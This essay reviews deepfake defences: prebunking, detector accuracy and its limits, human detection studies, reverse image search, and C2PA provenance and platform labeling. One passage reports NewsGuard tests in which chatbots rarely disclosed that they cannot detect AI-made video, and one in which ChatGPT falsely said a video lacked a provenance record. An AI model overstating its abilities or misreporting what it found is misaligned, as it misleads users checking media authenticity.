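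The risk is probably greatest where institutions are weakest. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on the conflict in Sudan, argues that allegations of fakery encourage people to reject genuine information they don't like. It also notes that there is little research on fragile states, where people often distrust institutions and know little about AI. Helmus himself expects deepfakes to do more harm in developing countries. Teaching people to mistrust video that has no record of its origin could add to that harm if witnesses there are less likely to own equipment that creates one.

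A milder lesson would avoid much of this. Teachers could tell people to treat video without a record as unconfirmed and to look for a second angle, a named witness or a reporter who has checked it. Viewers would then withhold judgment instead of assuming the footage is fake. Helmus uses the word "mistrust," which could mean either withholding judgment or assuming fakery.

### Warning about a particular fake

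Prebunking means telling people about a false claim or manipulation technique before they encounter it. Prebunking a single expected fake gives people no reason to doubt other videos.

Helmus and Holynska describe how, on January 14, 2022, the US government revealed intelligence that Russia was planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as an excuse to invade. The government later added that Russia intended to make a video with staged corpses, destroyed buildings, fake Ukrainian equipment and Russian-speaking actors. Russia reportedly dropped the operation but invaded anyway.

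In March 2022, a deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy urging Ukrainians to surrender. Ukraine's government had warned about two weeks earlier that such a video might be coming, and Zelenskyy quickly responded with a video of his own. Helmus and Holynska call the deepfake "poorly crafted," and it might have failed without any warning, though the episode is often considered a success for prebunking. Viewers had reason to believe Zelenskyy's video because it came from his official account, but general mistrust of video would have made it less effective.

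Specific prebunking is hard because somebody has to learn about the fake in advance. An official at Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation told Helmus and Holynska that it is harder than correcting false stories afterward. The US disclosure depended on secret intelligence and officials willing to release it, so nobody can prebunk every forged clip in an election this way.

Prebunking a technique doesn't require intelligence gathering. Helmus and Holynska cite a randomized trial by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues of five 90-second videos, each on one form of manipulation, such as scapegoating or emotional language. All five improved people's ability to tell manipulative content from other content. Such lessons fit Helmus's second track better than just announcing that deepfakes exist, although the trial covered rhetoric, not synthetic video.

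Propagandists can also imitate prebunking. The Ukrainian official said that Russia sometimes builds an "information alibi" before an attack by announcing that Ukraine is about to bomb a place that Russia plans to bomb. Such an announcement looks much like the American disclosure of January 2022 to someone who trusts neither government.

### Can people distrust video but trust institutions?

In 2024, Helmus and Holynska made "build and maintain trust" one of their main lessons from Ukraine. They argue that disinformation takes hold most easily where people lack trust in government and other key institutions. They recommend honest, open communication and warn that adversaries can exploit low public trust in the US military.

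This advice is in tension with the 2022 proposal but doesn't contradict it. A person can doubt an anonymous clip and still trust a broadcaster that has checked it. Helmus's proposal seems to require both, since a provenance record is useful only to people who trust whoever vouches for it. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* likewise argues that certificates of authenticity mean nothing to citizens who distrust the certifier.

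It is unclear whether people keep the two kinds of trust separate in practice. Experts convened by the British government in March 2024 concluded that awareness of deepfakes can lower trust in institutions generally, especially the media and government (Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025)). They relied partly on the Vaccari and Chadwick experiment, which measured trust in news on social media, not in institutions generally. The Schiff team found that politicians' false claims of fakery did not reduce general trust in the media. None of these researchers taught people to mistrust unrecorded video and trust recorded video, so Helmus's proposal remains untested.

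The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2019) that recordings act as a backstop for testimony, because people who disagree about what happened can check the tape. Deepfakes threaten to take this check away. Gavin Wilde, a former National Security Council official who studies information warfare, argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) for putting effort into better institutional backstops instead of digital ones. In Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, he also points to the long history of fakery in audiovisual media.

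On Wilde's view, video alone was never enough to justify belief. Newspapers, courts and other institutions decided which recordings deserved trust and suffered consequences when they were wrong. The failure of the liar's dividend in court and the response to the surrender deepfake are some evidence for this. If Wilde is right, Helmus's 2024 advice matters more than his 2022 proposal, and the most useful lesson is how to find someone reliable who has checked the footage.

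AI also makes that checking harder. A reporter who phones a witness can't be sure the voice is real, and anyone can cheaply generate a convincing website for an organization that doesn't exist, as Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* describes. Institutions will need money and staff to keep up, and an audience that has learned to distrust video may be slow to notice which institutions still check carefully.

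## How does media literacy fit with detection and provenance?

Helmus makes five recommendations in his 2022 primer, and media literacy is the third. Each covers something that the other four miss:

| Recommendation | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames, deterrence and intelligence on foreign deepfake projects | Can stop a fake before anyone sees it | Domestic actors |
| Detection | Can screen huge numbers of files without their makers' cooperation | Fakes from unfamiliar generators |
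| Media literacy | Also covers shallow fakes and false text | Viewers who don't bother to check |
| Verification tools for journalists and civic groups | Can trace where footage came from and who spread it | Speed, since a person has to investigate |
| Provenance | Gives people a reason to trust real footage | Files without a record |

The slowed-down Pelosi clip shows why Helmus wants several defenses. A detector that looks for synthetic faces would find none, because the footage was real. A provenance record could have revealed the edit, but only if the original recording had one. A reporter could have found the interview at normal speed, though probably after the clip had spread. Until then, viewers would have had to ask for themselves who had posted it and why.

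Helmus reviews legal bans in the primer, but they are not among the five. When NATO DEEP Dive asked him about regulation in 2023, he said he "would probably not bet on" the state laws surviving in court. He was right about California, where a federal judge struck down a newer state law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*). That trial court ruling doesn't settle the matter for other states.

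More than two dozen states had laws on election deepfakes by April 2026, according to The American Prospect, but most only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. The Republican Senate committee's deepfake of James Talarico carried a disclosure in tiny letters in the bottom right-hand corner. Disclosures still rely on viewers to notice and understand them.

### Why he doubts detection will be enough

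Detectors learn from labeled examples of real and fake media. Helmus explains their main weakness through generative adversarial networks, which produced the deepfakes he was writing about. One network makes images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the first improves by correcting whatever the second catches. A good detector can therefore help train a network to make more convincing fakes. Publishing a detection method also helps forgers improve, though more slowly, as happened in 2018 when they quickly fixed the unnatural blinking that had given deepfakes away.

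Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *VendorBench-100* that image generators now mostly use a different technique, diffusion. The arms race doesn't depend on the older technique, though, because a forger can test a new fake against any publicly available detector.

Helmus also cites a RAND colleague, Christian Johnson, who argues that detection has a mathematical limit. In a simple version of the argument, a detector classifies equal numbers of real and generated videos. Its accuracy can be at most (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* measures how much the two groups differ statistically, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *d* is 0.6, no detector can exceed 80 percent accuracy. As generators improve, *d* approaches 0 and the best possible accuracy approaches 50 percent, no better than guessing.

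Helmus cites a Facebook contest with more than 2,000 entrants as evidence that detectors were already struggling. In the 2020 results, detectors were 82 percent accurate on a public set of deepfakes but only 65 percent accurate on real-world examples that the entrants had not seen.

Those numbers are old, but newer tests show the same weakness. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven modern generators. They measured how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so a score of 50 percent is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 44 and 70 percent on these clips, compared with 76 to 94 percent on an established collection of face swaps and animated faces.

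This doesn't mean that generators have reached Johnson's limit, because all nine detectors had trained on a collection of face manipulations from 2019. When the researchers retrained the best one on clips from a single new generator, it scored at least 93 percent on three of the four commercial generators, though it stayed at 70 percent on the fourth. Retraining it on another generator's clips slightly lowered its average score. Detectors can also go out of date within months. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), one detector's score fell from 99.7 to 90.2 percent on a newer version of the collection it had trained on.

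Commercial deepfake detectors tend to be more accurate than open-source ones. On deepfakes that circulated in 2024, the best commercial product was 82 percent accurate, while three open-source models scored between 61 and 69 percent. However, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81 percent with an open model by tuning it more carefully. A detector with about 80 percent accuracy can help decide which videos a person should examine, but it makes too many errors to give a final verdict. A bad product can also score high on accuracy if most of the test items are fake. In the *VendorBench-100* test, 79 of the 100 images were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate.

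### His remedies for detection

The first of Helmus's three proposals for helping detectors is a "deepfake zoo," a shared collection of known fakes for training them. The *DF26* retraining results suggest this would help, provided that someone keeps adding fakes from many new generators.

The second approach is to spread "radioactive" data, meaning videos with invisible changes that leave a recognizable mark on any model trained on them. In one experiment Helmus cites, researchers could identify such a model even when only 1 percent of its training data carried the changes. A forger who trained a model on a private collection of unmarked videos could avoid detection this way. Following Tim Hwang, Helmus sees a benefit in making forgers bear the cost of assembling such a collection.

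Helmus's third recommendation is to keep the best detectors away from the public, perhaps in a government "strategic reserve" for fakes that threaten national security. This conflicts with his fourth, which is to give journalists and civic groups, in the United States and abroad, easy access to high-quality detectors. Forgers might get hold of a detector through any newsroom that has one. Helmus suggests that government, companies and other groups could decide together who gets access, but he expects coordination to be difficult.

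The detectors already available to the public are not very robust. In August 2026, Indicator, a news outlet that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies. It found six and fooled all but one.

### How well people do without tools

Helmus's RAND colleagues tested whether people could spot deepfakes unaided. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) showed each participant four short videos about climate change, with a different speaker in each, such as the activist Greta Thunberg. Participants were randomly assigned to see either the real speaker or a deepfake arguing the opposite of that speaker's views. The participants were American adults, teachers, school principals, middle school students and students at Carnegie Mellon University.

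Between 27 and 50 percent of answers were wrong or "cannot tell," depending on the group. *America May Not Be Ready for the Looming Tsunami of Deepfakes* (RAND, 2022), the researchers' summary, says more than 2,000 people were wrong over a third of the time. Adults recognized 46 percent of the deepfakes, and the Carnegie Mellon students recognized 80 percent. Teachers and principals did worse on deepfakes than on real videos, which is a problem for a plan that relies on schools.

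Doss and his colleagues also asked people what they had looked at when judging the videos. Adults, principals and teachers who considered overall video quality were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to identify a deepfake. People who used what they knew about the speaker's views were 38 to 48 points more likely to recognize a real video, but that knowledge helped less reliably with fakes. The researchers recommend teaching people about social context, though their data support this mainly as a way to help people keep believing real footage. The data are also correlational, so the people who used context may have been better judges anyway.

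Visual flaws are a weaker guide now. In the *DF26* study, about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognized 76.0 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the fakes. They did worst on a generator that started from the first frame of a real video, catching 25.2 percent of its clips. They mistook real clips for fakes at nearly the same rate, 24.0 percent, so they probably saw nothing wrong with these fakes. The test was hard because the clips were five seconds long and had no sound, but the volunteers still caught about three-quarters of the fakes from two other generators. Viewers don't know which generator made a video, so even after being taught to look for flaws, they can't know when to trust what they see.

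### Reverse image search and other verification tools

Checking the source doesn't depend on how good the fake looks. The best-known tool for this is reverse image search, which also works on a screenshot from a video. MediaWise, the Poynter Institute's media-literacy program, made a short video that teaches older people how to use it.

Helmus writes in the primer that finding identical content would suggest that the suspicious item is authentic, but a popular fake also has many identical copies. Searching for copies helps when it turns up an older or fuller version that shows the original date, place or wording, so it is well suited to shallow fakes and old pictures with new captions.

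Reverse image search works badly on a scene that AI has invented because there is no original to find, so an empty result doesn't show that the image is real. Helmus describes propagandists using AI-generated faces in profile pictures because investigators had learned to trace stolen photos.

Helmus lists free tools for professionals, including some that split a video into frames for searching and others that look for copied areas within a picture. He also wants better tools, such as a search engine for video, a tracker that traces a story across platforms to its first appearance, and maps of the accounts that spread it. Ordinary viewers can get some help from professionals through Factchequeado, a fact-checking network for Latino audiences, by sending suspicious posts over WhatsApp for its staff to check.

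General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for detection tools and provenance checks. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on AI-made videos, they rarely disclosed that they couldn't detect such material: ChatGPT did so in 2.5 percent of tests, Gemini in 10 percent and Grok in 13 percent. The Decoder found that ChatGPT, running a model that OpenAI has since replaced, said a video had no provenance record when it had one. Media-literacy lessons now also need to warn against relying on chatbots for these checks.

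### How a provenance record works

Provenance systems document real material rather than look for fakes. A camera with the feature switched on records the time, place and type of device. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data that changes if the data change, and signs the hash and the recorded information with a secret key. Editing software can add each change to the history and sign again. On a website that supports the system, viewers can click a small encircled "i" to see the original picture and the list of edits. Software checks the signature and recomputes the hash, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

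Adobe, the *New York Times* and others developed this system. In January 2022, an industry coalition called C2PA published a common standard, and records that follow it are called Content Credentials.

A valid provenance record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, since a photographer can sign a photo of a staged scene. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, warn that an ordinary offline camera without special secure hardware can't protect its records well enough to justify high confidence in them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent security analysis, adds that the standard guarantees detection of changes only to the credentials and certain parts of the file.

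Helmus's own concern is more practical: even when photographers turn the feature on, many companies have to support it.

### Adoption in 2026

Many companies have formally adopted the standard. Leica sold the first consumer camera that supports it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and image generators now attach credentials to their output. But screenshots, file conversion and most uploads remove them. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted a clip from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and all of them stripped out the credentials. Only YouTube told users that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

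Labeling has since improved from a low base. Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-made posts. In its March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14 percent (15 of 105). Platforms miss posts partly because companies don't all read one another's signals. IPTC, a news-industry standards body, notes that Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

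In January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its foreign partners described one way to recover lost records. An invisible watermark in the picture, combined with a matching system, leads back to a stored copy of the credentials. Young and colleagues also favor pairing signed records with watermarks.

Governments now require some disclosure. According to Satish M's *AI Labels Everywhere* (2026), the European Union's transparency rules for AI began to apply in 2026. California passed a law in October 2025 that requires large platforms to make information about AI generation or alteration "conspicuously available."

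Most of this effort goes into marking AI-made material, whereas Helmus mainly wanted provenance to support real footage. The difference matters because propagandists can choose a generator that adds no mark. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes something closer to his idea, a "captured with a camera" notice that YouTube introduced in 2024. The notice appears in the expanded description of some videos, so viewers again have to look for it.

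### What people need to learn about labels and credentials

A credential helps only people who notice it and know what it means. Young and colleagues report general confusion about what these technologies are for and call for public education. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone might use AI to change a trivial detail of a genuine news photo so that a platform labels the whole picture as AI-made. A viewer who knows to open the provenance record and can see where the edit was made is harder to fool.

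An "AI-generated" label on a detected fake similarly shows how the video was made, but not whether its claims are true. Helmus cites a review of 24 attempts to correct health misinformation on social media, which found that corrections generally work, but those corrections told people that a claim was wrong.

Media literacy training, in turn, depends on signals reliable enough to teach. Suppose that 20 percent of posts are AI-made and platforms never label real ones as AI-made. At the labeling rates in the March audit, an unlabeled post would still be AI-made about 8 percent of the time on LinkedIn and 18 percent on Instagram. Viewers would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing label on Instagram, and a lesson that encouraged people to rely on labels could leave them worse off.

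Platforms have begun to offer media literacy and provenance together, as Helmus hoped. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 and says it has labeled more than 3 billion items, according to C2PA (2026). The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok is also launching an AI-literacy hub in its app and worked with the National Association for Media Literacy Education on a guide to recognizing AI content.

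The hardest thing to teach is how to judge a video with no provenance record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of such a video as unresolved, which leaves a role for detectors and reporters. Young's team at Microsoft wants media literacy to help keep people from dismissing genuine footage just because it lacks credentials. Helmus's long-term proposal is instead to encourage mistrust of footage without credentials. The Microsoft team's advice is the safer lesson for now because platforms still strip credentials from uploads.
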